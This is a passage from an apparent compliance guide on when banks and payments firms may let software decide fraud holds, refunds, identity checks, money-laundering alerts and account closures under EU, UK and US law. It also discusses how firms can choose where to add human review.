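After suspending an ordinary transfer, the bank must promptly tell the customer what information or action it needs and explain the risks in terms the customer can understand. It must make all reasonable efforts to reach the customer by the end of the next business day, and give the customer a way to contact it at any time. It then decides whether to execute the payment. If it refuses, it must normally give specific reasons and explain how the customer can correct the decision. It may not charge a fee for refusing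 a payment over suspected fraud.

Instant transfers work differently because the bank has only ten seconds from receiving the order to notify the customer of a refusal. It need not contact the customer first and may base its decision on its monitoring and other available information. The legislators evidently expected software to make these refusals. This supports the argument that EU law authorises automated refusals under Article 22 of the GDPR, but the compromise text does not say so directly, and the exception for decisions authorised by law also requires suitable safeguards.

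The bank has more incentive to suspend a payment than to release it. If it has justified reasons to suspect fraud and releases the payment, the customer bears none of the loss, unless they committed the fraud. Article 65 sets no comparable compensation for a customer whose genuine transfer arrives late, although the bank must prove that it complied with the article. An analyst who releases a payment with a high fraud score may also leave evidence that the bank had reasons to stop it. Analysts should therefore record why they released a payment, or they may learn to block anything the software flags.

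The payee's bank also makes a decision. Under Article 69, it may return money that it has justified reasons to suspect is fraudulent, and must do so if the reasons are "clear and incontrovertible". A firm that both sends and receives payments needs separate entries for outgoing and incoming transfers, since different teams may handle them.

#### Blocked cards and access to a person

Article 51 allows a firm to block a payment instrument, such as a card, over security concerns or suspected fraud. If the instrument has a credit line, the firm may also block it because of a significantly higher risk that the customer can't repay. The firm must give the customer specific reasons before the block if possible, and immediately afterwards if not, unless another law prohibits disclosing them. It must assess within two business days whether the reasons still apply, and it must unblock or replace the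 instrument once they no longer apply.

Article 51 doesn't require a person to make that assessment. Software could rerun its checks after two days and keep the card blocked, making the continued block fully automated. Article 51 also concerns payment instruments, not whole accounts, so a firm can't assume that its deadline covers every freeze. Two business days would still be a reasonable upper limit for a firm's own freeze policy.

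Article 53 gives customers a right to free human support when they report a lost or stolen card or ask the firm to unblock one. It must be available at least during business hours, in an official language of the country where the firm provides the service. But the article does not require the person who answers to have any power over the block. The register should show review on request only if that person can lift the block or send the case to someone who can.

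Firms will also have to share information about suspected fraudsters with each other. Article 83a bars a firm from ending a customer relationship, or affecting a future application, solely because of information it received from another firm and has not assessed. This would rule out a program that closes an account as soon as a name appears on a shared list. The article does not specify that a person has to assess the information, so a firm could argue that further automated checks are enough.

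#### Refunds for impersonation fraud

Article 59 entitles consumers to a refund if a fraudster pretended to be their bank, using communication channels attributed to that bank, and manipulated them into making a payment. The consumer must notify the bank without undue delay and report the fraud to the police. The bank has 15 business days from receiving the notice and the police report to refund the full amount or justify a refusal. It may refuse if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the consumer, and it bears the burden of proof.

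Before concluding that the consumer was at fault, the bank must invite them to describe what happened and include the answer in its assessment. If the consumer doesn't reply, the bank must not treat silence alone as proof of fault. A queue rule that refuses a claim after 14 days without an answer would therefore breach Article 59 if the bank had no other evidence of fault. Software could send the invitation, but it would also have to take account of a free-text reply, such as a description of a frightening telephone call, and the bank would need to show that it had done so.

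The Portugal Brief notes that many scams fall outside the article, such as those in which the fraudster poses as a relative, a police officer or an investment adviser. An automated first check on a claim therefore has to distinguish a caller who posed as the bank from one who posed as the police. If it misclassifies a caller who posed as the bank, the claim ends before anyone considers the consumer's conduct.

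### C-70/25 and software that refuses refunds

A different rule applies when the customer did not authorise the payment. On 15 October 2026 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a case about a Polish bank's customer who was selling something online. According to the court's *Payment services* (2026), a supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website, where she entered her login details. The fraudster used them to transfer about €700 from her account. She told the bank the next day, but it refused a refund because it considered her grossly negligent.

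The court held that the bank had to refund her first. Under PSD2, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment immediately, and at the latest by the end of the next business day after it learns of the payment. The only exception is when the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports them to the competent national authority. Gross negligence by the customer doesn't justify withholding the refund. The bank may seek the money back later, but it has to prove the negligence.

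The court reasoned that customers would otherwise face the cost and inconvenience of suing for their refunds. The bank now has to sue if it wants the customer to bear the loss.

If a bank's refund software estimates how careless a customer was and refuses claims with high scores, the bank will have to stop these refusals. Sending the claims to a human handler would not help, because a person can't lawfully refuse them on that ground either.

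The bank can still automate decisions to pay refunds, and it should make payment the default at the deadline. If a customer reports a theft on Monday, the refund is due by the end of Tuesday, provided both are business days. If the claim is still in a queue then, the program should pay it unless someone has recorded grounds for suspecting the customer and reported those grounds to the authority.

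A fraud score alone is a poor basis for using the exception, because the authority needs to know why the bank suspects this customer. For example, the disputed transfer may have come from the customer's usual phone and gone to another account in the customer's name. The judgment does not require a person to assess those facts, but Article 22 of the GDPR may require it if withholding the refund significantly affects the customer.

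The bank may also dispute that the payment was unauthorised. The judgment does not prevent this, so a bank could relabel negligence cases as authorised payments. But PSD2 puts the burden of proof on the bank, and a record of a correct login is not necessarily enough to prove authorisation. In the Polish case the fraudster had the customer's real login details, so a program that treated every correct login as the customer's consent would have wrongly classified the payment as authorised.

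The register therefore needs separate entries for refunds paid, refusals because the bank considers the payment authorised, refusals because it suspects the customer of fraud, and later attempts to recover refunded money. The legal team should confirm whether the bank may recover that money by debiting the customer's account or must claim it another way.

The Payment Services Regulation will relax part of this rule. Article 56 of the Council of the EU's compromise text lets a bank take up to 15 business days to investigate if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect gross negligence and gives them to the customer in writing. The bank must then pay the refund or justify its refusal. A bank that programs this delay into its software before the regulation applies would break current law.

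### UK payment delays and scam refunds

UK firms normally have to deliver a transfer by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have allowed a firm to delay certain sterling transfers until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. By the end of the next business day, the firm must have established reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It may use the extra time only to contact the customer or a third party, such as the police, to decide whether to make the payment.

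The firm must normally tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and any information the firm needs. It is liable for interest and charges the customer incurs because of the delay. These rules do not require a person to decide, so the hold's required class is fully automated, with the UK data protection safeguards if the hold has a significant effect. But a firm that holds a payment for four days without anyone contacting the customer would struggle to explain why it needed the time.

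The Payment Systems Regulator's rules on authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money, took effect on 7 October 2024. They cover payments between UK accounts over the Faster Payments system, and parallel rules cover CHAPS, which mainly handles large transfers. The sending firm must reimburse an eligible victim within five business days, up to £85,000 a claim, and may deduct an excess of up to £100. It can pause this deadline to gather information, but it must decide by the end of the thirty-fifth business day. The sending and receiving firms normally share the cost equally.

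Ana's claim for the £4,000 deposit would probably qualify under the UK scheme, which covers many kinds of deception. The EU's Article 59 would not cover her because the fraudster posed as a landlord, not as her bank.

The sending firm may refuse a claim if the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent in not taking certain precautions, such as heeding a specific warning. The negligence exception does not apply to a customer whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. The rules do not explicitly require a person to decide. However, software that refuses claims because customers clicked through a warning would also have to identify vulnerable customers, including those who had never told the firm about an illness or bereavement.

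UK law's refund deadline for unauthorised payments, and its fraud exception, closely resemble those in PSD2. C-70/25 does not bind UK courts, but they may consider it. A UK firm that withholds these refunds over alleged gross negligence should therefore ask its legal team to reconsider the practice.

### Investigations under US Regulation E

Regulation E governs how US banks investigate unauthorised electronic transfers from consumer accounts. A bank generally has ten business days after the customer reports the error to investigate and decide. It can take up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the account within those ten business days, and up to 90 days for certain cases, such as debit card purchases in shops and transfers from new accounts. Once it decides, it has one business day to correct an error and three to report the result. If it finds no error, it must explain its findings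 in writing and tell the customer of their right to see the documents it relied on.

Regulation E does not require a person to investigate, so it allows decisions on refund claims to be fully automated. A bank that refuses a claim on the first day never has to provide provisional credit, which gives it a reason to automate refusals. The main limit is that the bank must actually investigate the claim before refusing it.

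In July 2022 the CFPB and the OCC fined Bank of America a total of $225 million over its handling of prepaid cards that carried state unemployment benefits. The CFPB found that the bank had replaced reasonable investigations with an automated fraud filter that used a simple set of flags. The filter led the bank to freeze accounts and deny claims, and legitimate cardholders then had great difficulty regaining access to their benefits. The case concerned a faulty filter, so it does not show that every automated refusal is unlawful. A bank that relies on software should still be able to show which facts it examined in each claim.

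US and EU law treat careless customers differently. Under the official interpretation of Regulation E, a bank may not increase a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer because the customer was negligent, for example by writing a PIN on a card, although late reporting can increase it. Regulation E generally does not cover transfers that customers are tricked into making themselves, so Ana would have no claim under it for her deposit.

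### How often firms stop genuine payments

Firms rarely publish how many genuine payments they stop, and the figures they do publish can be hard to compare. Suppose customers make one million transfers, of which 500 are fraudulent. The bank's software stops 400 of the fraudulent transfers and 1,999 (0.2%) of the 999,500 genuine ones. The bank could truthfully report an error rate of 0.2%, because that is the share of all genuine transfers it stopped. Yet a reviewer who sees only the stopped transfers would find that 83% of them were genuine (1,999 ÷ 2,399).

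The Payment Services Regulation will fill only part of this gap. Article 82 requires firms to report how many refunds they refused and why, so regulators will be able to compare refusals. It does not require firms to report genuine payments that they stopped by mistake.

A firm can estimate how many of the payments it stopped were genuine by contacting a random sample of affected customers. A customer's confirmation is good evidence that a declined card purchase was genuine. It is weaker evidence for a transfer, because people in the middle of a scam often confirm the payment, and the fraudster may have told them to. For held transfers, the firm should check the sample again some weeks later, when victims have had time to discover the fraud.

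### Required classes and review deadlines

As in the table of credit decisions, "conditional" means the class depends on Article 22 of the GDPR, and the UK entries assume the firm provides the data protection safeguards. Money-laundering law can change how a hold or freeze is treated.

| Decision | Required class | EU deadline | UK deadline | US deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline a card payment | EU: conditional, though most single declines have no significant effect. UK and US: fully automated | None for a single decline. New regulation: reassess a blocked card within two business days | None for a single decline | None in Regulation E |
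| Hold a transfer | EU: conditional. UK and US: fully automated | New regulation: end of the next business day, or ten seconds for an instant transfer | End of the fourth business day, if the conditions for a delay apply | None in Regulation E |
| Start an account freeze | EU: conditional. UK and US: fully automated | None before the freeze starts | None before the freeze starts | None in Regulation E |
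| Continue an account freeze | Mandatory human review if the firm's policy requires it; otherwise as for the start | The firm's own limit. New regulation: two business days for a blocked payment instrument | The firm's own limit | The firm's own limit |
| Refuse a refund | EU: conditional, and never for gross negligence at the first stage under current law. UK and US: fully automated | Unauthorised payment: end of the next business day. New regulation: 15 business days if the bank suspects the customer of fraud or gross negligence, and for impersonation claims | Unauthorised payment: end of the next business day. Scam claim: five business days, or 35 at most with pauses | Ten business days, or 45 days with provisional credit (90 in certain cases) |

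## Identity checks, money-laundering controls and account closure

Under its money-laundering controls, a firm can turn away an applicant, hold a payment or close an account. From 10 July 2027, the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1624*) will require "meaningful human intervention" in automated decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer. If that means a person must consider every case before a decision is made, firms in the EU will no longer be able to open accounts instantly.

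### Identity checks and risk ratings

The software compared Ana's two photographs and checked her passport for signs of tampering. Firms commonly let software accept clear matches and send doubtful ones to a person, who examines the pictures and the document. A request for a better photograph is not a refusal, but if the software closes the application after a third failed attempt, that is a fully automated refusal.

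The person who examines a doubtful passport may work for the firm's identity supplier. If the firm automatically refuses everyone the supplier rejects, that employee decides the case. The register should therefore record what the employee can see, because someone who sees only two cropped photos of faces cannot tell that a damaged passport explains the mismatch.

The *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026), from the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), cover the sources a firm may use to verify identity and the features that electronic identification must have. A firm can use them to decide what evidence it needs, but Article 76(5) of the regulation sets out the role a person must play.

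Software also gives each customer a risk rating, based on facts such as country of residence, occupation and the products they want. The rating determines how much information the firm asks for and how closely it monitors the account. Ana would not notice a low rating, but with a high one she might have to prove where her savings came from before she could use the account. In the typical process KPMG describes, compliance staff validate the decision at the end, or a specialist centre does if the case is high-risk.

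Customers' risk ratings change over time. AMLA published its final guidelines on monitoring customers on 2 December 2026. According to Abbott Pugh (2026), in *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*, AMLA expects firms to detect changes in a company's ownership, for example from company registers, and such a change may trigger a review. Software can check the registers for changes every month, leaving an analyst to decide whether a new shareholder makes the customer riskier.

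### Sanctions name matching

Sanctions lists contain names that people spell in several ways, so screening software looks for near matches as well as exact ones. An analyst then compares details such as date of birth, nationality and address. If the match is real, sanctions law requires the firm to freeze the person's assets. The analyst decides whether the customer is the person on the list, but has no discretion over the freeze.

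The register needs separate entries for the hold, release and freeze that can follow a possible sanctions match. A hold that starts when software finds a possible match is fully automated. So is the release of a payment when software dismisses a match because the birth years are thirty years apart. If an analyst confirms the match before the freeze begins, the freeze is recommendation-only, or mandatory human review if the firm's policy requires that confirmation. Sanctions law does not generally require a person to confirm a match first, but a firm that froze accounts based on a name alone would regularly freeze the wrong customer's account.

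Name matching misses people who hide behind companies and intermediaries. The Electronic Money Association, a trade body for payments firms, argued in its *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026) that name screening should remain the main defence. It said that detecting evasion may depend more on trained staff than on software that looks for patterns, and asked AMLA to delete the expectation that monitoring frameworks detect evasion. Abbott Pugh reports that the final guidelines still include an expectation that monitoring be able to identify evasion through intermediaries and ownership structures. Analysts will probably need longer to resolve these alerts than to check a name match by comparing birth dates.

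### What Article 76(5) covers

Article 76(5) allows firms to make automated decisions, including decisions that involve AI, on three conditions:

- The systems may use only data that the firm obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer checks, which includes ongoing monitoring.
- A person must intervene meaningfully in certain decisions, to make sure that they are accurate and appropriate.
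- The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspicion.

The human intervention condition covers decisions to start, refuse or maintain a business relationship. It also covers decisions to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, meaning a one-off transaction outside a continuing relationship, such as a cash remittance for a walk-in customer. It covers decisions to increase or decrease the extent of customer checks too, so a firm needs a register entry for changes in risk ratings that have this effect, even if the customer notices only a request for a document.

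The money-laundering law covers acceptances as well as refusals, whereas most protections in credit and data protection law matter mainly to people who have received an adverse outcome. This makes sense because wrongly accepting a criminal harms the law's purpose as much as wrongly refusing an honest applicant harms the applicant.

Blocking one payment on an existing account is not on the list. The customer already has a relationship with the firm, so the payment is not an occasional transaction, and the firm can hold it automatically if GDPR Article 22 allows. A firm could not safely use this gap to block every payment on an account for two months, because it would then struggle to argue that it had maintained the relationship.

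Some firms may also breach the condition on data without realising it. The regulation lets firms share information about risky customers in partnerships, but the rules for this are in a different chapter from the rules on customer checks. Read literally, the condition therefore bars a firm from using information from a partnership in an automated decision to refuse someone. A separate rule already forbids firms from acting on such information without assessing it.

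The legal scholars Roussos and Hajduk (2025), in *Harnessing AI for AML/CFT*, describe Article 76(5) as the first specific legal provision on banks' use of AI against money laundering. Banks were using AI for this purpose long before that. Roussos and Hajduk say a Dutch court's 2022 decision in a dispute between the bank Bunq and the Dutch central bank had already opened the way to AI in risk monitoring. They also argue that the EU rules do not explicitly require firms to use AI, so a firm that finds the conditions too demanding can keep its manual process.

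### Whether a person must consider every case

Read strictly, Article 76(5) requires a person to consider each listed decision before it takes effect. KPMG describes a similar rule, "a clear requirement for real human involvement in every decision", but doesn't specify when the person has to be involved.

The wording gives this reading good support. The condition applies to "any decision" on the list, and the intervention must ensure the accuracy of "such a decision". A person who never saw an application cannot ensure that the firm decided it accurately. The right to challenge a decision is a separate condition, so the condition on human intervention would add very little if review on request were enough to meet it. Where firms share AI-produced information, Article 75 requires only "adequate human oversight". The different phrase for decisions about customers suggests that the legislators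 wanted more than someone supervising the system as a whole.

There are also good arguments against the strict reading. Article 76(5) does not say that the person must act first, whereas the AI Act expressly requires two people to verify a biometric match before anyone acts on it. In the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive, "human intervention" means something a customer can obtain after software has decided. Article 76(5) also begins by permitting automated decisions, and that permission would have little effect if a person had to make every decision. A defender of the strict reading could reply that software may still gather the evidence and propose the answer, which is most of the work.

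The volume of reviews is also a problem. Nonnemann, in *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing*, writes that automated processing requires human oversight, but that manual review of every customer or transaction is "no longer realistic" for large institutions. Risk ratings are the clearest example. If a bank has two million customers and new data changes the checks for 1% of them overnight, the strict reading requires 20,000 reviews by morning. The legislators probably did not intend this, but impracticality alone does not change the wording of the regulation.

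If a person need not consider every case, a firm still has to choose some form of intervention:

- **Escalation** sends doubtful cases to a person before they take effect. It puts human judgement where the software is most likely to be wrong, and is the easiest of these options to defend.
- **Sampling** lets a person find faults in the system, but nobody considers the cases outside the sample. The ICO rejects spot checks for this reason in its UK draft. That draft does not apply in the EU, though its reasoning would be awkward for a firm that relied on sampling.
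- **Review on request** is the weakest option because of the separate right to challenge a decision. It also does nothing about wrongful acceptances, since a money launderer will not ask the firm to look again.

Regulators have not settled the question. AMLA's guidelines interpret the duty to monitor customers in Article 26, not Article 76(5). A&O Shearman's *AMLA consults on draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring of business relationships* (2026) reports that the June draft called for effective human oversight of analytical tools where appropriate, a softer standard. The EU data protection authorities' 2017 guidelines on the GDPR help interpret the word "meaningful", but they do not specify how many decisions under this newer law need a reviewer. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran says the Central Bank of Ireland supports innovation in fighting financial crime but wants meaningful oversight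 by senior management. Senior managers can oversee a system without reading individual applications.

Privacy First (2026), a Dutch privacy foundation, complained that AMLA's draft never mentioned that human intervention must be meaningful. It wants a ban on automated risk profiling and doubts that a person can judge from software's output whether someone is a criminal, because people tend to believe the computer. If that doubt is justified, the strict reading would cost firms a great deal and protect customers less than it appears to.

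A clerk who confirmed each application in eight seconds would not satisfy it. Until AMLA or a court decides the point, a firm can sensibly have a person consider every refusal and closure, since there are few of them and mistakes are serious. Having a person consider every acceptance would cost more.

### The effect on instant account opening

Suppose a firm receives 30,000 applications a month. Its software proposes accepting 27,000 and marks the other 3,000 as doubtful or likely to be refused. Each review takes six minutes.

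| Reading | What a person considers | Staff time a month | Who gets an instant account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case first | All 30,000 applications | 3,000 hours | Nobody |
| Escalation | The 3,000 doubtful cases | 300 hours | 27,000 applicants |
| Sampling | A random 5% of all applications, after the decision | 150 hours | 27,000 applicants |
| Review on request | 60 challenges, if 2% of the 3,000 are refused applicants who object | 6 hours | 27,000 applicants |

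At 150 working hours a month, the strict reading would require 20 full-time reviewers, compared with two for escalation. Someone who applied on Saturday night would also have to wait until a reviewer was on shift.

On the strict reading, a firm probably could not open a limited account at once and have a person approve it the next morning. The regulation defines a business relationship by whether the parties expect it to last when they first make contact, so a limited account is likely to count as one from the moment it opens. Remittance shops would find the strict reading easier to comply with than app-based firms because a clerk is already at the counter, but the clerk would need the authority and training to refuse the transaction.

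### Transaction alerts

Once an account is open, software raises an alert when it finds a suspicious pattern, such as a series of cash deposits that leave the account the same day. An analyst reads each alert and either closes it or passes it to an investigator. The Electronic Money Association says most payments firms monitor mainly after the payment has gone through, to avoid delaying legitimate customers. Most alerts at such a firm therefore don't delay a payment, and closing one changes nothing for the customer. The firm should still add alert handling to its register, because an alert can lead to a frozen or closed account.

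Software can close some alerts without an analyst, and AMLA's *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship* (2026) proposed rules for this in June. According to CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, a firm could close alerts automatically only if automated analysis found no suspicious or unusual activity or other material sign of risk. A firm should check this rule against the final December text before relying on it.

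The software itself decides which alerts it may close, so the firm needs an independent check. Suppose software closes 6,000 of 10,000 alerts in a month, and investigators reread a random 300 of the closed alerts and find none that the firm should have reported. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because even if 1% of the closed alerts, or 60 of the 6,000, had deserved a report, a sample of 300 would include none of them about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰).

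A firm can calculate two different false-positive rates from the same alerts. If its system raises 10,000 alerts, analysts read 4,000 of them and the firm reports 200, then the rate is 95% of the alerts analysts read but 98% of all alerts. Neither figure is a true rate of false alarms, because an analyst may close an alert for lack of evidence when the customer is laundering money. The rates that software vendors quote are of little use unless the vendor explains which alerts it counted and what it treated as a false positive, and a firm should calculate its own.

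### Who decides to report a suspicion

A suspicious activity report goes to a national financial intelligence unit, which analyses such reports for the police and other authorities. The report does not itself change the customer's access to money, but it often comes with a hold.

Article 69 of the EU regulation makes the firm responsible for reporting and requires it to assess its customers' activity against everything relevant it knows. The regulation gives the task of sending the report to a named compliance officer, so a program that filed reports under the officer's name would be hard to defend. The firm must keep a record of each assessment, including those made by software, for five years after the customer relationship ends, even if it reported nothing. It must also hold a suspect transaction until it has reported and followed any instructions. If it hears nothing within three working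 days, it may go ahead after assessing the risks.

UK law more clearly places the judgement on an individual. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, an employee of a bank or payments firm who suspects money laundering, or has reasonable grounds to, must tell the firm's nominated officer. The Money Laundering Regulations 2017 require that officer to consider the disclosure and determine whether it gives grounds for suspicion. An officer who fails to make a required report to the National Crime Agency can commit a crime. Once an employee has raised a case, it must therefore be classed as mandatory human review.

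These UK duties begin when someone raises a concern. They do not require a person to read every alert, so software may close one that no employee has seen. But a firm whose software closed alerts about obvious laundering could breach its separate duty to scrutinise transactions.

In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act rules make the bank responsible for reporting suspicious activity. The bank must appoint someone to run its compliance programme, but that person does not have to be the one who decides whether to report. A bank generally has 30 days to report after it first detects the relevant facts, or 60 if it has no suspect. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 directs the Treasury to create streamlined ways, including automated ones, to file simple reports. In October 2025 the Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, said that banks need not document a decision not to report. Article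 77 requires that record in the EU, so a bank active in both regions cannot follow the US practice there.

### Tipping off and explanations

A firm usually may not tell a customer that it suspects them. Article 73 of the EU regulation bars firms from telling a customer that they have assessed the customer's transactions for suspicion, have sent a report or may be carrying out a money-laundering analysis. UK and US law contain similar bans on revealing reports.

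This is hard to reconcile with the right to an explanation in Article 76(5). The exception covers a report of suspicion but does not expressly cover the account closure that follows it. If Ana asks why the firm closed her account, the firm may have to answer without mentioning the analysis that led to the closure. It could truthfully say that she did not provide documents about her deposits, if that was a reason, but it should not invent a commercial reason.

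A closure letter without an explanation also amounts to a warning if every other customer receives a detailed one. Firms can reduce this risk by using the same limited wording for a broad group of closures, including ordinary ones. They should also check automatic messages, because an app notification such as "your payment is with our money-laundering team" discloses the analysis before any employee has considered whether to disclose it.

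Investigative secrecy harms innocent customers, who cannot correct a mistake if nobody tells them what it is. Privacy First argues that this secrecy prevents independent scrutiny of the whole system. A reviewer inside the firm may be the only person who can see both the suspicion and the customer's side. Careful review is therefore more valuable here than for a credit refusal, which the applicant can dispute point by point.

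### Closing an account

Software can flag accounts for closure, for example when a customer has not answered a request for documents or has triggered several alerts. An investigator then reads the file and decides whether to close the account. If a scheduled job closes the account instead, Article 76(5) will apply from July 2027, because the firm has automated a decision not to maintain the relationship.

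Firms may restrict an account before closing it. According to CMS, AMLA's draft allowed a firm that could not obtain updated information to suspend transactions temporarily before ending the relationship. The Electronic Money Association objected that the draft did not limit how long a suspension could last. Privacy First wanted firms to give customers enough time to reply and to telephone them if an answer was unsatisfactory. A firm can meet both concerns by setting its own time limit and requiring a person to review any suspension that reaches that limit, as with a fraud freeze.

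In the UK, the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025 took effect on 28 April 2026. For open-ended contracts made from that date, a payments firm must normally give at least 90 days' notice of closure, up from two months. It must also give a specific explanation and tell the customer how to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Exceptions include some for crime and failed customer checks, and a firm need not give reasons if doing so would be unlawful.

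The UK rules do not require a person to decide whether to close an account, but they do require a specific reason, so a program that produces generic reasons will not comply. The ninety-day notice period also gives a person ample time to read the file before the closure takes effect. Cases that fall under an exception deserve the most attention, because those customers may lose their accounts quickly and learn little about why.

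EU payments law requires firms to give two months' notice before ending an open-ended contract, though a firm that cannot complete its money-laundering checks may have to end it sooner. The United States has no general federal notice period for closing a deposit account.

### Required classes

In the table, "disputed" means that human review is mandatory under a strict reading of Article 76(5), while a looser reading lets software decide if the firm provides some other meaningful intervention and GDPR Article 22 allows it. "Conditional" means that the class depends only on Article 22, which also governs the disputed rows until 10 July 2027. The UK entries assume that the firm provides the data protection safeguards.

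| Decision | EU from 10 July 2027 | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept an applicant | Disputed | Fully automated | Fully automated |
| Refuse an applicant, including after a failed identity check | Disputed | Fully automated | Fully automated |
| Increase or decrease customer checks | Disputed | Fully automated | Fully automated |
| Carry out or refuse an occasional transaction | Disputed | Fully automated | Fully automated |
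| Hold one payment on an existing account | Conditional | Fully automated | Fully automated |
| Freeze assets after a sanctions match | Conditional | Fully automated | Fully automated |
| Close an alert without a report | Fully automated, within the limits in AMLA's guidelines | Fully automated, unless an employee has raised the case with the nominated officer | Fully automated |
| Report a suspicion | Mandatory human review, since the compliance officer must send the report | Mandatory human review by the nominated officer | Fully automated, though a bank's policy may require a person |
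| Close an account | Disputed | Fully automated, normally with 90 days' notice for newer contracts | Fully automated |

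## Choosing where to add human review when the law leaves a choice

Even where the law lets software decide alone, a firm can require human review. Review costs money and makes customers wait, so the firm has to choose where to use it. Some harms justify a rule that a person always considers the case first. For high-volume decisions, such as whether to stop a suspicious transfer, the firm can calculate which cases are worth reviewing.

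### Writing a stricter requirement into policy

A policy raises a decision's required class only if it forbids the outcome until a person has considered the case, as in "No account closes until an investigator has read the file." A policy that "high-risk decisions receive appropriate human oversight" doesn't raise the class, because staff can't tell which cases have to wait. The policy should specify the outcome, the customers it covers, the reviewer's post and what happens if nobody reads the case in time.

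A firm can use reviewers without making review mandatory. To choose whether to require it, managers can ask what they would want if half the reviewers were ill. If they would let software decide held transfers until staff return, the policy can still class those decisions as fully automated. The policy should require review of account closures if managers would rather leave accounts open than close them before a reviewer has read the case.

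### Factors that make review worthwhile

Severity is how badly a wrong outcome harms the customer. Reversibility is how much of that harm the firm can undo. For example, lifting an account freeze doesn't undo an eviction if the freeze made the customer miss rent. Vulnerability makes the same outcome worse for some customers, such as someone with dementia or someone with no other account, and the firm often doesn't know which customers are vulnerable.

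Model uncertainty is how likely the software is to be wrong about a given kind of case. It is higher for a new product or a new type of fraud, because past error rates are a poor guide to either. Novelty is temporary, so a firm can review every refusal from a new model for three months and then reconsider. It should write the end date into the policy, or the review may stop informally when the team gets busy.

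The time available determines whether a person can consider the case before the outcome takes effect. A lack of time for review does not make a decision any safer, so the firm can limit the harm instead, for example by shortening an automatic freeze.

### How a total score hides a severe harm

Many firms would rate each factor from 1 to 5, add the ratings and require human review when the total is high enough. For example, a firm might leave out the time factor, rate two decisions on the other five and require review at 15 points or more.

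| Factor (5 is worst) | Closing a long-standing account | Refusing a small pay-later purchase with a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 5 | 2 |
| Irreversibility | 5 | 1 |
| Customer vulnerability | 2 | 3 |
| Model uncertainty | 1 | 4 |
| Novelty | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 14 | 15 |

The firm would send the small purchase to a reviewer who has no time to read it, and let software close accounts without human review. Account closure has the worst possible ratings for severity and irreversibility, but the model's familiarity and accuracy offset them. That accuracy does not reduce the harm to the few customers whose accounts the software wrongly closes.

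Changing the weights only partly helps, because in any weighted total, low ratings on some factors can offset a high rating on another. If severity and irreversibility count double, the closure scores 24 and the purchase 18, and a proportionally higher threshold of 21 separates them correctly. But a long account freeze rated 5 for severity, 3 for irreversibility and 1 for everything else would score 19, so software could continue it without review.

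The ratings are also rough. Adding them treats a severity of 4 as twice as bad as a severity of 2, which it isn't in any measurable sense. A vulnerability rating of 2 may describe a group in which most customers would manage but a few would go without food.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule such as "no closure without a person" avoids the problem because nothing can offset it, so a team can't automate closures by lowering a rating from 3 to 2. The rule is also easy to check, since the log shows whether a reviewer considered each closure in time.

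Under this rule, people also review cases that don't need it. If a firm closes 900 accounts a month and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 225 hours a month. Suppose 600 of those accounts are empty and have been unused for two years. Exempting them cuts the work to 75 hours. Staff can check the exemption as easily as the rule itself, because it depends on the balance and the date of last use.

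A fixed rule can also push staff towards outcomes it doesn't cover. If closing an account requires human review and restricting one doesn't, a busy team may leave accounts restricted for months. The rule should therefore require review of long restrictions too.

After a firm applies its fixed rules, scores are still useful for comparing the decisions those rules don't cover. The firm can use them to choose which of ten automated decisions gets the next reviewer, provided it keeps the separate ratings visible.

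### Supervisors' guidance on matching oversight to risk

Financial supervisors also differ over whether to scale controls to risk or to name the decisions that need human review. Singapore mostly scales controls. In November 2025 its central bank, MAS, proposed that firms apply controls in proportion to the risk they had assessed, according to its announcement, republished by Mondo Visione as *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). *From principles to practice*, a guide by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the proposed risk factors as impact, complexity and reliance on the AI. A firm that added up ratings for these three could still let a simple, well-understood model close accounts without human review.

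The proposals would set stricter standards for human oversight and testing of AI used in customer-facing or regulated activities, such as credit decisions, according to Bird & Bird's *Singapore*. Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (2026) adds that the proposals also covered automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite contrary evidence, and decision fatigue, the decline in judgement after many decisions in a row. Both would make a reviewer less useful than the policy assumes.

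MAS kept the proportionate approach in its final guidelines of October 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that firms may tailor their approach to their risk profiles. Tan notes that respondents to the consultation strongly supported this, and MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for AI agents. Firms can get practical help from a handbook that MAS published in March 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a consortium of 24 organisations, including banks and insurers, helped to develop it.

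The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) comes closer to a fixed rule. Its guidance note of 11 February 2026, which CBUAE (2026) announced publicly on 23 February, singles out "high-impact decisions". FinBox's *What the CBUAE's AI guidance means for credit decisioning in the UAE* explains that these are determinations made using AI that materially affect a customer's access to financial products or services, such as a decision on a loan application. The note describes three models of oversight:

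- With a human in the loop, AI makes a recommendation and a person has full authority to approve or reject it.
- With a human on the loop, AI handles routine work while a person monitors it and can step in.
- With a human out of the loop, AI works without direct human involvement, which the note restricts to low-risk processes that are not material.

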